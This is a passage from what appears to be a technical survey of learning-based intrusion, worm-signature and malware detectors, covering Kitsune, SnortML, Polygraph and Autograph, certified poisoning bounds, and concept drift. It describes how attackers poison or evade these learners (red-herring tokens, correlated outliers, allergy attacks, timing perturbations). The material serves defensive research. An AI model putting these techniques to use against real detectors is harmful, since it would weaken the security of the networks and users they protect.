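Data sanitisation does not solve the problem either. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues proposed training many small detectors on separate stretches of traffic and using earlier ones to clean the data for the next. Kloft and Laskov reply that an attacker who knows these detectors can send points that all of them accept.

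### Certified bounds for models that keep learning

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general way to limit the damage from poisoning. It assumes an attacker who sees the model after every update and uses that to choose the next poison point. The paper calculates a certificate, which is an upper bound on the attacker's long-run average damage.

Let θ be the model, such as a centre or a list of weights, and let ℓ(θ) be the damage it causes. The researchers look for a function λ and a number C such that, for every possible model and every poison point the attacker may use,

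E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + ℓ(θ) ≤ C

Here θ′ is the model after the next update, and E is the average over whether the next point is poisoned and which harmless point arrives if it isn't. Adding up these inequalities over many updates cancels all the λ terms except the first and last. Over a long run those two hardly affect the average, so the average damage is at most C. This bound holds for any attacker strategy, because the inequality holds for every choice the attacker can make at every step. A computer can search for the λ that gives the smallest C.

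Bose and colleagues worked this out for a running mean with the same update as average-out, apart from optional random noise. Their poison points must stay within a fixed distance R of the true mean, so even an attacker who sends all the data cannot move the average position of the centre by more than R. In the centroid detector, the permitted region moves with the centre, so an attacker who sends all the traffic can keep moving the centre further. An operator could add a fixed outer boundary, but the detector could not then follow legitimate traffic beyond it.

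They also derived certificates for linear classifiers that learn by gradient descent, with a penalty on large weights. They tested these on pairs of image classes, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and on a model that scores the helpfulness of chatbot answers. In the image tests, the damage from three kinds of attack always stayed below the certificate. The learning rate and penalty size made a large difference, and poor choices left the classifier vulnerable. A defender can therefore choose these settings by weighing the certificate against ordinary accuracy on similar data.

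The tests did not include spam, network traffic or malware. The certificates also require the distribution of harmless data to stay the same. Like the limit for the centroid detector, they therefore do not cover an attack made while normal traffic is changing.

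## Kitsune and intrusion detection on live networks

Kitsune examines each packet on a local network and uses a set of small neural networks to learn what is normal, whereas a centroid detector compares every web request with a single centre. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) designed Kitsune for cheap routers, which can't store hours of traffic or wait for an expert to label it. Kitsune therefore learns from each packet once, without labels, and then discards the packet.

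### Statistics that fade with time

A single packet reveals little, because a request to open a connection may come from an ordinary visitor or be one of millions in a flood. Kitsune therefore describes each packet by the recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two computers or programs, including the packets' size, number and timing.

For each stream of traffic, it stores a weight w, a sum LS and a sum of squares SS. When a new packet arrives t seconds after the last one, Kitsune first multiplies all three by

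2^(−λt)

and then adds the new packet, which has a weight of 1. The mean is LS/w, and the variance is SS/w − (LS/w)². A higher λ makes old packets fade faster. Suppose λ is 1 and a stream has a weight of 10 and a mean packet size of 1,000 bytes. After one second, the weight has halved to 5. If a 100-byte packet then arrives, the mean falls to 850 bytes, compared with 918 if the old packets had kept their full weight.

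Kitsune calculates 23 such statistics at each of five fading rates, which cover periods from a tenth of a second to a minute. This gives 115 features per packet.

### Networks that copy their input

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower middle layer. It can do this well only by using regularities in the training data, such as two features that always rise together. Traffic without those regularities produces a poor copy. The size of the error is

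RMSE = √(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n)

where x is the input, y the copy and n the number of features.

Kitsune divides the features into many groups and gives each group its own small autoencoder. To form the groups, it measures the distance between two features as 1 minus their correlation and joins the closest ones into a tree. It then cuts the tree from the top until no group exceeds a size chosen by the user, such as ten.

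A final autoencoder takes the errors of all the others as input and learns which errors normally occur together. If two errors usually rise together, a rise in only one can be a stronger sign of trouble than its size suggests. Kitsune can raise an alarm when the final autoencoder's own error exceeds φβ, where φ is its largest error during training and β is a sensitivity setting of at least 1.

Small autoencoders also save time, because the computation in each one grows with the square of its number of inputs. On one core of a Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap single-board computer, Kitsune processed about 1,000 packets a second with one large autoencoder and 5,400 with 35 small ones. The surveillance cameras in the tests each sent 195 to 350 packets a second.

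### When the learning stops

Kitsune learns online in the strict sense, but only during a training period that the user sets. Afterwards, it keeps updating its traffic statistics with each packet, but the feature groups and the autoencoders' weights stay fixed. In most of the tests, training covered the first million packets, or 8 to 33 minutes of traffic. Such a short period might not include a nightly backup or a busy Monday morning.

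Mirsky and colleagues assume the training traffic is clean, and warn that an attacker already in the network may escape detection. They suggest Kitsune could score each packet first and learn only from those with low scores, which might let it keep learning indefinitely. But the backbone detector chose its training data in much the same way, and the slow poisoning attack got past it. An operator therefore has to choose between updates that an attacker can poison and a fixed model that becomes outdated.

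An attacker can also try to exhaust Kitsune's memory by sending packets with random addresses, since Kitsune keeps separate statistics for each new pair of addresses. The statistics for about 1,000 network links fit into a megabyte. Mirsky and colleagues recommend limiting the number of stored statistics and deleting those whose weights have decayed to nearly zero.

### Results on nine attacks

The researchers tested Kitsune on a network of eight surveillance cameras and on a Wi-Fi network with nine smart devices and three PCs. The eight attacks on the camera network included scans, floods, a physical wiretap and the insertion of a recorded clip into live video. On the Wi-Fi network, the researchers infected a camera with Mirai, malware that takes over devices whose owners have kept the default password.

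Overall, Kitsune did better than two other online anomaly detectors. On six of the nine attacks, it also had a lower equal error rate than a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical method that could go through the training data many times. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal.

Some comparisons used a threshold at which one normal packet in 1,000 causes a false alarm. The camera network carried roughly 500 to 2,000 packets a second, so that threshold would produce a false alarm every half second to two seconds unless the software grouped the alarms. The researchers also measured detection with no false alarms at all, but they chose that threshold using knowledge of the test traffic, which an operator would not have.

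### One feature against 115

The Mirai test turned out to be easy. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) compares Kitsune with a boxplot, a standard way of finding outliers, that used only the number of packets in the last ten seconds. If Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of this number in clean traffic, the boxplot method treats traffic as normal when the number lies between

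Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) and Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁)

With quartiles of 900 and 1,100 packets, for example, anything below 600 or above 1,400 would count as an attack. The simple method did better than Kitsune:

| Detector | AUC | Malicious packets detected at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% |
| Boxplot on packet frequency | 0.998 | 99.6% |

In this recording, the attack changes the packet frequency drastically, and all harmless traffic seems to stop when the attack begins. The result shows that success on this recording is no evidence that a detector needs 115 features and a set of neural networks. A real infection would probably account for a tiny share of the traffic, so the result doesn't show that a boxplot would catch Mirai on a real network. Nor does it show that Kitsune is useless against other attacks.

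Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations Versus Reality*, compared published detectors on several public traffic datasets. Of the 15 systems they considered, eight failed with errors, and they tested four, including Kitsune. A deep neural network had the highest average F1 score, but no system was best on every dataset. The deep network came first on one dataset of attacks on smart devices, and HELAD, a detector that builds on Kitsune, came first on another.

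Autoencoders need normal traffic for training, but some datasets had no separate recording of it. For those datasets, Hesford and colleagues trained the autoencoders on the harmless traffic at the start of a recording, which often gave poor results. An operator who installs Kitsune on a busy network has a similar problem, because nobody can be sure that the first half hour of traffic is both free of attacks and typical.

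### Evading an autoencoder

*Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (2019) tests Kitsune against an attacker who knows the trained model and changes its feature values directly. This kind of attack can evade Kitsune, but the attacker still has to produce packets with those values. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is difficult to alter a packet to evade a detector while keeping its structure valid. Each packet also changes Kitsune's statistics at all five fading rates, which makes many combinations of feature values impossible to produce with any traffic.

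In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) used PANDA, an attack that turns 235 packets into a black-and-white image with one row per packet. The attacker changes only the pixels that encode the time between packets, in whichever direction makes the traffic look more normal to an autoencoder, and can then convert the image back into packets.

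The altered images evaded the autoencoder, which was not Kitsune's. But when the researchers saved the result as a packet file, they had to round the packet times to whole microseconds and keep them in order. The scores then returned to nearly their original, malicious level.

Bunzel and Siwakoti also built a second autoencoder to detect such tampering from the packet times. It caught 98.6% of the altered sequences and wrongly flagged one of 1,342 unaltered ones. These sequences came from the saved files, so many of them might not have evaded the original detector. The researchers also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the second autoencoder. An attacker who did could change other parts of the packets.

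### Updating a detector without forgetting old attacks

A fixed detector can fail even if nobody tries to evade it. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, divided two public collections of traffic into "historical" and "drifted" parts and tested several ways of updating a neural network. Their own method is called DriftXpert. Two of the others date from 2025: A-NIDS generates artificial copies of old traffic to train on, while SSF selects representative new samples and discards outdated ones. The table shows the results on the CICIDS-2017 collection when the drifted part contained new kinds of attack:

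| Model | Old attacks detected | New attacks detected | Harmless new traffic wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old traffic only | 99.98% | 40% | 21% |
| Trained on new traffic only | 0.6% | 98% | 1.5% |
| Old model, briefly retrained on new traffic | 10% | 98% | 5% |
| SSF | 99% | 57% | 40% |
| A-NIDS | 64% | 98% | 1.3% |
| DriftXpert | 75% | 99% | 2.2% |

Training only on new traffic made the model forget almost every old attack, which is a problem because attackers can reuse old methods. DriftXpert retained more than A-NIDS but still missed a quarter of the old attacks. Its 2.2% false alarm rate would also be far too high on a network where attacks are rare.

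DriftXpert looks for drift without labels. It groups the neural network's internal representations of old traffic into clusters and checks whether recent traffic contains many more outliers. This method could miss concept drift that leaves the traffic's distribution unchanged. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* says such drift is harder to notice and does more damage than data drift.

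When DriftXpert finds drift, it trains a new model in the background, so it learns online in the broad sense. It keeps the new model's representations close to the old one's, combines the weights of the two models and leaves the first layer unchanged. It needs labels for the new traffic but doesn't need the old traffic, which may be too large or too private to store. For a test on several months of a large company's traffic in early 2026, the company's existing security system supplied the labels and experts checked them by hand.

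Zha and colleagues divided the public collections by traffic characteristics rather than by date, so the table doesn't show how quickly a detector becomes outdated. They also excluded drift that an attacker causes deliberately.

### Labels in industrial control systems

*Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Online Learning Algorithms* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a correct label arrives after every prediction. Industrial control systems are the computers and networks that operate equipment such as power grids and pipelines. The data came from a simulated power system (78,377 samples) and a laboratory gas pipeline (274,628 samples). The features included electrical measurements, control commands and the system's responses.

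The classifiers update after each sample. They include the perceptron and the passive-aggressive, confidence-weighted and AROW rules, all of which other researchers had tried on web addresses. Li and colleagues also tested cost-sensitive rules, which give more weight to errors on the rarer class. One of them uses the loss

max(0, c_y − y(w·x))

where c_y is 1 for a normal sample and ρ for an attack. The value of ρ depends on how many normal samples there are per attack. In the pipeline data this ratio is 3.57, and with ρ at that value the classifier keeps adjusting its weights until an attack scores 3.57 instead of 1.

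Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for attacks and for normal samples, so random guessing gives 50%:

| Update rule | Balanced accuracy, power system | Balanced accuracy, gas pipeline | Pipeline attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 48.4% | 47.7% | 15.4% |
| Passive-aggressive (a version for noisy data) | 48.9% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Confidence-weighted | 50.2% | 50.3% | 8.5% |
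| AROW | 49.4% | 49.9% | 2.3% |
| Cost-sensitive gradient descent | 53.9% | 62.1% | 36.1% |
| The same with adaptive regularisation | 54.2% | 62.1% | 36.7% |

Li and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that online learning can detect these attacks effectively. The ordinary rules did no better than guessing. On the pipeline data, the lowest error rate was 23.3%, while a program that called every sample normal would have had an error rate of 21.9%.

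Even the advantage of the cost-sensitive rules is uncertain, because the ordinary rules may have been tested on far less data. On the pipeline data, the published averages for the ordinary rules are all consistent with a test on just 49 samples, 13 of them attacks, and most of the results vary by several percentage points between runs. The results for the cost-sensitive rules hardly vary and are consistent with a test on the full data set.

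The researchers also shuffled the samples before each run. This removed any gradual change over time, so the experiment can't show whether online learning helps a detector keep up with drift.

In the laboratory, the experimenters had labels because they had launched the attacks themselves. At a real plant, labels would have to come from operators, engineers or an investigation after an incident, and might arrive weeks late or never. An attack can also mislead the people who supply the labels. Li and colleagues describe how Stuxnet, the worm that probably targeted Iran's nuclear programme, sent false sensor readings to the monitoring systems while it changed the speed of the motors. An operator who trusted those readings would have labelled the attack as normal operation, and an online classifier would have learned to accept it.

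### Sommer and Paxson's argument

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few operators used learned anomaly detectors despite years of research. Their paper, *Outside the Closed World*, argues that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. A detector that treats everything unfamiliar as an attack needs training data that cover all normal activity, which is unrealistic on an open network.

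They also argued that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in most other uses of machine learning. A bad book recommendation or some missed spam does little harm, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can be very damaging. Normal traffic also varies so much that many harmless events look unusual. Even a correct alarm may show only that some traffic is abnormal, leaving the analyst to work out what it means.

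Their last objection was that researchers could rarely test detectors properly. Companies seldom share traffic because it contains private information, and the standard public datasets came from simulations in 1998 and 1999.

Newer collections have not solved this problem. The Mirai recording made detection too easy. Hesford and colleagues cite a comparison that found significant statistical differences between harmless traffic in three public collections and traffic from two real networks. Before using the CICIDS collections, Zha and colleagues had to deal with duplicate packets and wrong labels. They also removed about 30 of the 80 features, including addresses and port numbers, which could have let a model recognise the attacker's computer instead of the attack.

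The argument about variability may be weaker for industrial networks. Mantere and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues cite, argued that machine learning is more promising on these networks because their traffic is much less diverse. The poor results on the power and pipeline data don't refute this, since those classifiers learned from labelled attacks rather than from normal traffic alone.

### A learned detector that arrives trained

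Some widely used products now include learned detectors. Snort, an open-source intrusion detection program that Cisco maintains, relies mainly on signatures. Writing, testing and distributing a signature for a new attack can take days or weeks, according to Stack Overflow's *When the sensor starts thinking* (2026). In March 2024, Cisco's security research group, Talos, introduced SnortML, a neural network meant to provide some protection until a signature is available.

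SnortML runs alongside the signatures and classifies the parameters of web requests, such as the text a visitor types into a search box. It first detected SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into such a field, and later also command injection, which uses operating-system commands instead. Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* explains that the developers train the classifiers on both malicious and harmless traffic. The program then loads the trained models (Snort, 2024).

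SnortML therefore doesn't learn from the customer's traffic. Cisco emphasises that it runs entirely on the customer's firewall and sends no traffic to the cloud. Talos delivers new models in its regular update packages. Users can also build their own models in a separate step, which Snort demonstrates in a training video. SnortML learns online only in the broad sense, and only if Talos retrains the models on new data.

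SnortML's design avoids much of what Sommer and Paxson criticised. It looks for new variants of known types of attack, so it flags requests that resemble those attacks rather than everything unfamiliar. Its task is narrow, it has examples of both attacks and normal requests, and each alarm identifies the request to examine. Its adoption is therefore consistent with their argument and provides little evidence about whether a detector like Kitsune would work in practice.

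According to Cisco's *SnortML*, the SnortML detection rule is on by default only in the "Maximum Detection" policy, so customers with other policies have to enable it. SnortML can't inspect encrypted requests unless the firewall decrypts them first.

Cisco used SnortML alongside the usual detection rules on the network of the Black Hat security conference in 2025. Many participants were practising attacks in training sessions, so there was plenty to detect, but results from such a network are a poor guide to how many false alarms an ordinary company would get.

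An attacker can't poison SnortML by sending traffic to one customer, unless Talos uses that traffic for training. Evasion may be easier, because customers with the same update have the same model. An attacker who obtains a copy can test an exploit privately until it passes, then use it against other customers before the next update.

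## Polygraph and Autograph: learning worm signatures from traffic

Experts still write the signatures Snort mainly relies on, and a new one can take days. Worms in the early 2000s spread much faster. A worm breaks into a computer through a software flaw and uses that computer to attack others, so infections grow exponentially until few vulnerable computers remain. *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) cites an estimate that the worm Code Red cost $2.6 billion in lost productivity. It also cites simulations in which patching might have to begin before 5% of vulnerable computers were infected to keep infections below 50%. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) concluded that no response involving people could contain a modern worm.

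Researchers therefore built programs that extract signatures from network traffic. These programs learn online in the broad sense that they produce new signatures every few minutes or as new samples arrive. Their labels come from another detector, which is too slow or too inaccurate to block traffic itself.

### Autograph

Autograph first picks out senders that behave like infected computers. Many worms of the time looked for victims by trying addresses at random, including many unused ones. If a sender fails to connect to more than a set number of addresses, such as two, Autograph treats that sender's successful connections over the next 24 hours as suspicious.

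Autograph then looks for content that many suspicious connections share by cutting the data into blocks and counting how many connections contain each one. It ends a block wherever a checksum of the last few bytes matches a preset value, so most blocks stay the same when a byte is added. With fixed-length blocks, one extra byte would change the content of every later block. Autograph ignores blocks that come from only one sender and turns the most common remaining block into a signature. It then sets aside the connections that contain this block and repeats the process until its signatures cover, for example, 95% of the suspicious connections.

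Kim and Karp tested Autograph on a day of web traffic to a research institute in Berkeley. About 5% of the suspicious connections were harmless. With coverage set between 90% and 94.8%, the signatures matched every known worm connection and no harmless traffic. Above 94.8%, Autograph began to make signatures from the harmless connections. Kim and Karp created and checked the signatures on the same day's traffic, and did not expect the same settings to work elsewhere.

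The Autograph paper also reports a simulated outbreak of a worm like Code Red. A typical monitor working alone needed more than 9,000 seconds to collect five samples, by which time the worm had infected over 25% of vulnerable computers. With 63 monitors, the fastest collected five samples in just under 4,000 seconds, when fewer than 1% were infected. Sharing the addresses of scanning computers among the monitors cut the time to about 1,500 seconds.

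### Polygraph

A worm author can defeat a signature made from one long string by making the worm polymorphic, so that each copy is encrypted with a different key. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song examined more than fifteen software flaws and found that attacks on nearly all of them had to contain some fixed bytes to succeed. Some of these bytes belong to the network protocol, such as the word "GET" in a web request. Others are part of the memory address the attack redirects the server to.

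Each fixed piece, or token, may be too short to identify a worm alone, so Polygraph combines several in one of three ways. A conjunction signature matches traffic that contains all the tokens, in any order. An ordered signature also requires the tokens to be in a particular order. A weighted signature gives each token a score, as a naive Bayes spam filter does, and compares the total with a threshold.

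The researchers built polymorphic worms from real exploits, filling every byte that could vary with random values. They then counted how much harmless traffic each type of signature matched, using 125,301 web connections and a million requests to a server that looks up internet names (DNS):

| Signature | Harmless web connections matched | Harmless DNS requests matched |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single string | 92.5% | 0.33% |
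| Best single string | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% | 0% |
| Ordered tokens | 0.0008% | 0% |
| Weighted tokens | 0.008% | 0.0023% |

All of these signatures caught every test copy of the worms, and Polygraph needed only three samples to produce them. The token signatures differ little in absolute terms on web traffic, where 0.0008% is one connection, 0.0024% is three and 0.008% is ten.

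### Misleading the learner

These tests used worms whose authors were hiding from signatures but not trying to corrupt them. The table shows three attacks that do. The real worm always contains the tokens "GET" and "FF BF", the latter being two bytes of a memory address:

| Attack | Content of the suspicious samples | Result of the learning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GET, FF BF | The signature requires both tokens | The filter blocks the worm |
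| Red herring | GET, FF BF, K1, K2 | The signature requires all four tokens | The worm drops K2 and gets through |
| Correlated outlier | GET, FF BF and a few tokens typical of searches | Search tokens receive high scores | The filter blocks searches or misses the worm |
| Allergy | Ordinary requests for "/enrol" from computers that seem infected | The signature requires "/enrol" | The filter blocks enrolment |

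All three are poisoning attacks. The red herring is an integrity attack, the allergy attack is an availability attack, and the correlated outlier can be either.

### Red herrings

In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own system, Polygraph, a year after publishing it. They assumed that every training sample was correctly labeled. A defender can ensure this by running the vulnerable server under close observation and recording which requests take control of it. Even with correct labels, the attacker can still choose what a worm sample contains besides the exploit.

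In the simplest version of the attack, every copy of the worm initially carries the same useless tokens, and the conjunction signature includes them all. The worm then drops one token and gets past the signature. When the defender captures a new copy and updates the signature, the worm drops another. With 400 useless tokens, the attacker can repeat this 400 times, but the worm must be able to detect when the signature has changed.

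A randomised version avoids that difficulty. Each copy includes each of α useless tokens with probability p. After s samples, about α·pˢ of these tokens will have appeared in every sample by chance, so the signature requires them. A new copy gets past the signature unless it has all of them. The expected share of worms missed is

F(s) = 1 − p^(α·pˢ)

For 400 useless tokens, the formula gives:

| Probability p | Missed after 10 samples | After 100 samples | After 500 samples |
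|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Almost 100% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 0.995 | 85% | 70% | 15% |
| 0.999 | 33% | 30% | 22% |

Raising p keeps the signature unreliable for longer but hides the worm less well at first. Newsome and colleagues confirmed the formula with a real web server exploit. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, so replacing the padding with 400 two-byte tokens didn't make it longer.

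They then simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers while the defender monitored 1,000 addresses. A worm that scans at random reaches about 1,000 vulnerable computers for each sample the defender receives. Without red herrings, a correct signature after five samples limited the worm to 4,990 computers, or 0.5%. Dropping one token at a time raised the total to 330,000, and the randomised attack with p = 0.999 infected 305,000. The simulation favoured the defender by assuming everyone received each new signature instantly.

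Hamsa, a later system from another group, is less vulnerable because it stops adding tokens to a signature once the signature matches little enough harmless traffic. With p = 0.995 and 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of worms, while Polygraph's conjunction signature missed 70%.

Polygraph's weighted signature resists red herrings because Polygraph sets the threshold at a score that few harmless requests exceed. Tokens that never occur in harmless traffic don't affect this threshold, so red herrings only raise the worm's score. If Polygraph instead set the threshold just below the lowest score of any worm sample, red herrings would raise the threshold too, and the worm could again evade detection by dropping one.

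### Correlated outliers

The weighted signature is vulnerable to tokens that also occur in harmless traffic. Suppose 5% of harmless web requests are searches, which all contain the same ten tokens, and no other harmless request contains any of them. The attacker puts three of the ten, chosen at random, in each copy of the worm. Each token then appears in 30% of worm samples and 5% of harmless requests, so its presence multiplies the odds that a request is a worm by six.

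If the worm's real tokens occur together in one harmless request in 12,500, they contribute a factor of 12,500. The three search tokens contribute another 6³, which brings the worm's score to 2.7 million. But a harmless search contains all ten search tokens and scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, because the learner treats the ten tokens as independent evidence even though they always occur together.

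No threshold can now block the worm without blocking every search too. With the 0.001% false positive limit from the original tests, Polygraph would set the threshold above the searches' scores and miss every copy of the worm. If the operator tolerated more false positives than there are searches, Polygraph would block the searches. Collecting more samples does not help. As in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, correctly labelled harmful items make ordinary content look suspicious.

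Newsome and colleagues worked out that, in the search example, the attack succeeds if the worm's real tokens occur together in at least one harmless request in about 280,000. The attacker has to guess which ordinary tokens occur together and roughly how often, but the guess can be quite inaccurate.

An attacker who can also plant false samples has an easier task, because those samples can contain all ten search tokens without containing the exploit. It also helps to plant useless tokens in the harmless training traffic, which an attacker can do long before finding a flaw to exploit. This undermines a defense that Polygraph suggested, which was to use harmless traffic about a month old so that an attacker with a new exploit would have to wait before using it.

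### Allergy attacks

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) described an attack that doesn't require a worm. *Paper 4* (2007), a blog post about their work, explains that many signature generators detect attacks with one method and create signatures with another. An attacker can therefore trigger the detector with one kind of behaviour and supply unrelated, harmless content for the signature.

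An attacker might need only a few requests to make Autograph block legitimate traffic. In one of the better settings in Kim and Karp's tests, Autograph treated a sender as suspicious after three failed connections and looked for signatures once it had more than 15 suspicious connections. An attacker with two computers could make each one try three unused addresses and then send ordinary requests for a university's enrolment page. Sixteen such requests might be enough to produce a signature that blocks the page for everyone.

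Kim and Karp considered attackers who forge the sender's address, and proposed a check that these attackers would fail. The check does not stop attackers who use their own computers. Autograph also lets an administrator list common strings that must never become signatures, but an attacker can choose a string that isn't on the list.

Testing each signature on stored harmless traffic should catch attempts to block a popular page. The test would be less useful for a page that is new or busy only once a year. Using month-old traffic to guard against planted samples weakens the test further for new pages, because the stored traffic may contain no requests for them.

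Better detection of infected computers is the more direct defence. If the detector flags only requests that take control of a server, an ordinary enrolment request can't enter the suspicious samples. That would stop this allergy attack, but red herrings and correlated outliers work even when the samples are labelled correctly.

### A lower bound on mistakes

In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008), Venkataraman, Blum and Song asked whether a better learner could avoid such attacks. Their learner is strictly online and always receives correct labels.

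Suppose the true signature consists of n tokens, and the attacker adds decoys so that r candidates for each token look equally likely. There are then rⁿ possible signatures. The attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least

n·log₂ r

mistakes. To see why, suppose only one token is in doubt and a sample contains half of its candidates. If the learner calls the sample a worm, the true token may be in the other half. If it calls the sample harmless, the true token may be in the sample. Either answer can be wrong, and the mistake eliminates only half of the candidates. A learner that makes random choices can do better, but the attacker can still force half as many mistakes on average.

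The minimum is much higher if the learner must avoid one kind of error entirely. The last column is for two real tokens with 200 decoys each:

| Requirement | Mistakes an attacker can force | With 400 decoys in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | n·log₂ r | About 15 |
| Never block harmless traffic | n(r − 1) missed worms | 400 |
| Never miss a worm | rⁿ − 1 false alarms | 40,400 |

The second row applies to a conjunction learner, which removes a token from the signature only after a worm sample arrives without that token. An attacker who drops one decoy token at a time can therefore cause 400 misses.

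In the simulated outbreak, 15 missed samples would correspond to about 1.5% of vulnerable computers, compared with 33% for 400. Venkataraman and colleagues point out that Winnow, an older algorithm that multiplies weights instead of adding to them, makes at most about n(log r + log n) mistakes, which is not far above the minimum. But some of those mistakes would block harmless traffic, and the limit assumes correct labels, feedback after every sample and a worm whose real tokens never change.

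The task is also easier if the worm differs clearly from normal traffic. Suppose a signature has ten tokens, but no more than five of them ever appear together in normal traffic. If the learner only has to classify worms and regular traffic correctly, the lower bound on mistakes for linear classifiers falls to log₂ r, a tenth of the general one. A learner may still make more mistakes than this, since it is only a lower bound.

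### From worm samples to software flaws

In 2006, Newsome and colleagues wrote that no automatic system for generating worm signatures was yet in wide use. They recommended research on learners with proven limits on their mistakes and on programs that analyse how an attack affects the server. Such programs run the vulnerable software and trace which parts of a request let the attacker take control. Red herrings have no effect on the server, so the analysis can ignore them. But the defender has to run the vulnerable software at each monitoring point, which is harder than recording traffic as it enters a network.

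In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) used one sample exploit to find the flaw, then built a signature describing the inputs that can exploit it. Such a signature might match any field too long for the server's buffer, whatever text the field contains. It can therefore cover polymorphic copies without many samples from the attacker.

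Extracting common tokens also had a limitation unrelated to poisoning. Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues found in *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities* that Polygraph and Hamsa depend on an assumption that some software flaws do not meet.

Snort has not replaced its expert-written signatures with ones learned from each customer's traffic, and SnortML doesn't learn from that traffic either.

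## Windows and Android malware classifiers retrained as malware changes

Antivirus programs mainly look for malicious code in files, whereas the worm-signature systems looked for it in network traffic. Developers train classifiers for antivirus programs on large collections of malicious and harmless software, which antivirus engines or human analysts have labeled. Most of these classifiers learn online in the broad sense that developers retrain them every few weeks or months.

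### What a file reveals before and while it runs

Static analysis examines a file without running it. For Windows programs, many researchers use EMBER, a set of features from 2017. It includes how often each byte value occurs, what the file's header contains, which functions the program imports from system libraries, and how random each part of the file looks. A part that looks completely random probably contains compressed or encrypted code. For Android apps, the usual features are the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls.

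Dynamic analysis runs a file in a sandbox, an isolated computer that logs which processes the file starts, which other files it changes and which servers it contacts. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can take five minutes or more per file, and cites Microsoft's figure of 4.5 million new malware files blocked every day in 2025. Running each one for five minutes would keep more than 15,000 sandboxes busy around the clock.

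Static features usually take much less computation to extract, but not always. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, wanted to extract features from the apps in AndroZoo, which then contained over 8.5 million. Some of these features described which functions in an app call which others. The researchers estimated that extraction could take their three powerful servers up to three years, or about 11 seconds per app, so they used a sample.

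Malware authors can disguise static features by packing a program or adding useless code, and a routine update may change many of them by accident. These features are harder to change in a finished file, and Yang and colleagues treat only 17 of the 2,381 in one Windows collection as changeable without breaking the program or its file format. Behaviour is harder to disguise than static features. Ransomware, for example, still has to encrypt files. But malware can detect a sandbox and stay inactive inside it. The malicious files that Saul and colleagues' behavioural rules missed had much shorter sandbox reports than the ones they caught, and some of the missed files had crashed.

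### Linear models, boosted trees and neural networks

Drebin, a well-known Android classifier, is a linear support vector machine. Like the linear spam filters, it adds up one weight per feature, so it cannot learn that two features are suspicious only when they appear together.

A decision tree can learn this, because it asks a series of questions, such as whether a file imports a certain function and then whether its code looks encrypted. Boosted trees combine hundreds of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it:

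F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η·h_m(x)

F_{m−1} is the prediction of the first m − 1 trees, h_m is the new tree, and η is a small step size. Suppose the first trees give a malicious file a score of 0.6, and the correct score is 1. In the simplest version, the next tree is trained to predict the missing 0.4. If it predicts 0.4 and η is 0.1, the score rises to 0.64.

Neural networks can learn their own features, even from a file's raw bytes, but this does not always help. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites a comparison by EMBER's developers in which boosted trees with default settings slightly outperformed a neural network that read raw bytes.

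Developers usually retrain boosted trees from scratch, because the trees can't learn from a new example by adjusting weights, as a linear classifier can. The training program chooses the first question in each tree by comparing how well many possible questions divide the whole training set. If new files make a different first question better, every branch below it has to change. Later trees have to change too, since they correct the errors of the earlier ones. A developer can add new trees to the end of the sequence, but the outdated ones remain. Neural networks are easier to update, because training can continue from the current weights.

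Two Android systems, DroidOL and Casandra, learn online in the strict sense, updating after each labelled app. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) says this takes more computation than training once on a whole batch.

### Random splits and time-ordered tests

Published malware classifiers often score above 0.95 on F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are real) and recall R (the share of malware detected):

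F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Many of these scores come from ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher randomly divides the files into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. The classifier can therefore train on files from 2016 and be tested on files from 2014. It has probably also trained on a close variant of nearly every malicious file in the test set.

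Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They tested Drebin and MaMaDroid, which uses patterns in the order of function calls:

| How the test divides the apps | F1, Drebin | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
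| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The middle row shows a subtler mistake. If the malicious apps are older than the harmless ones, a classifier can tell them apart by the Android version they were written for.
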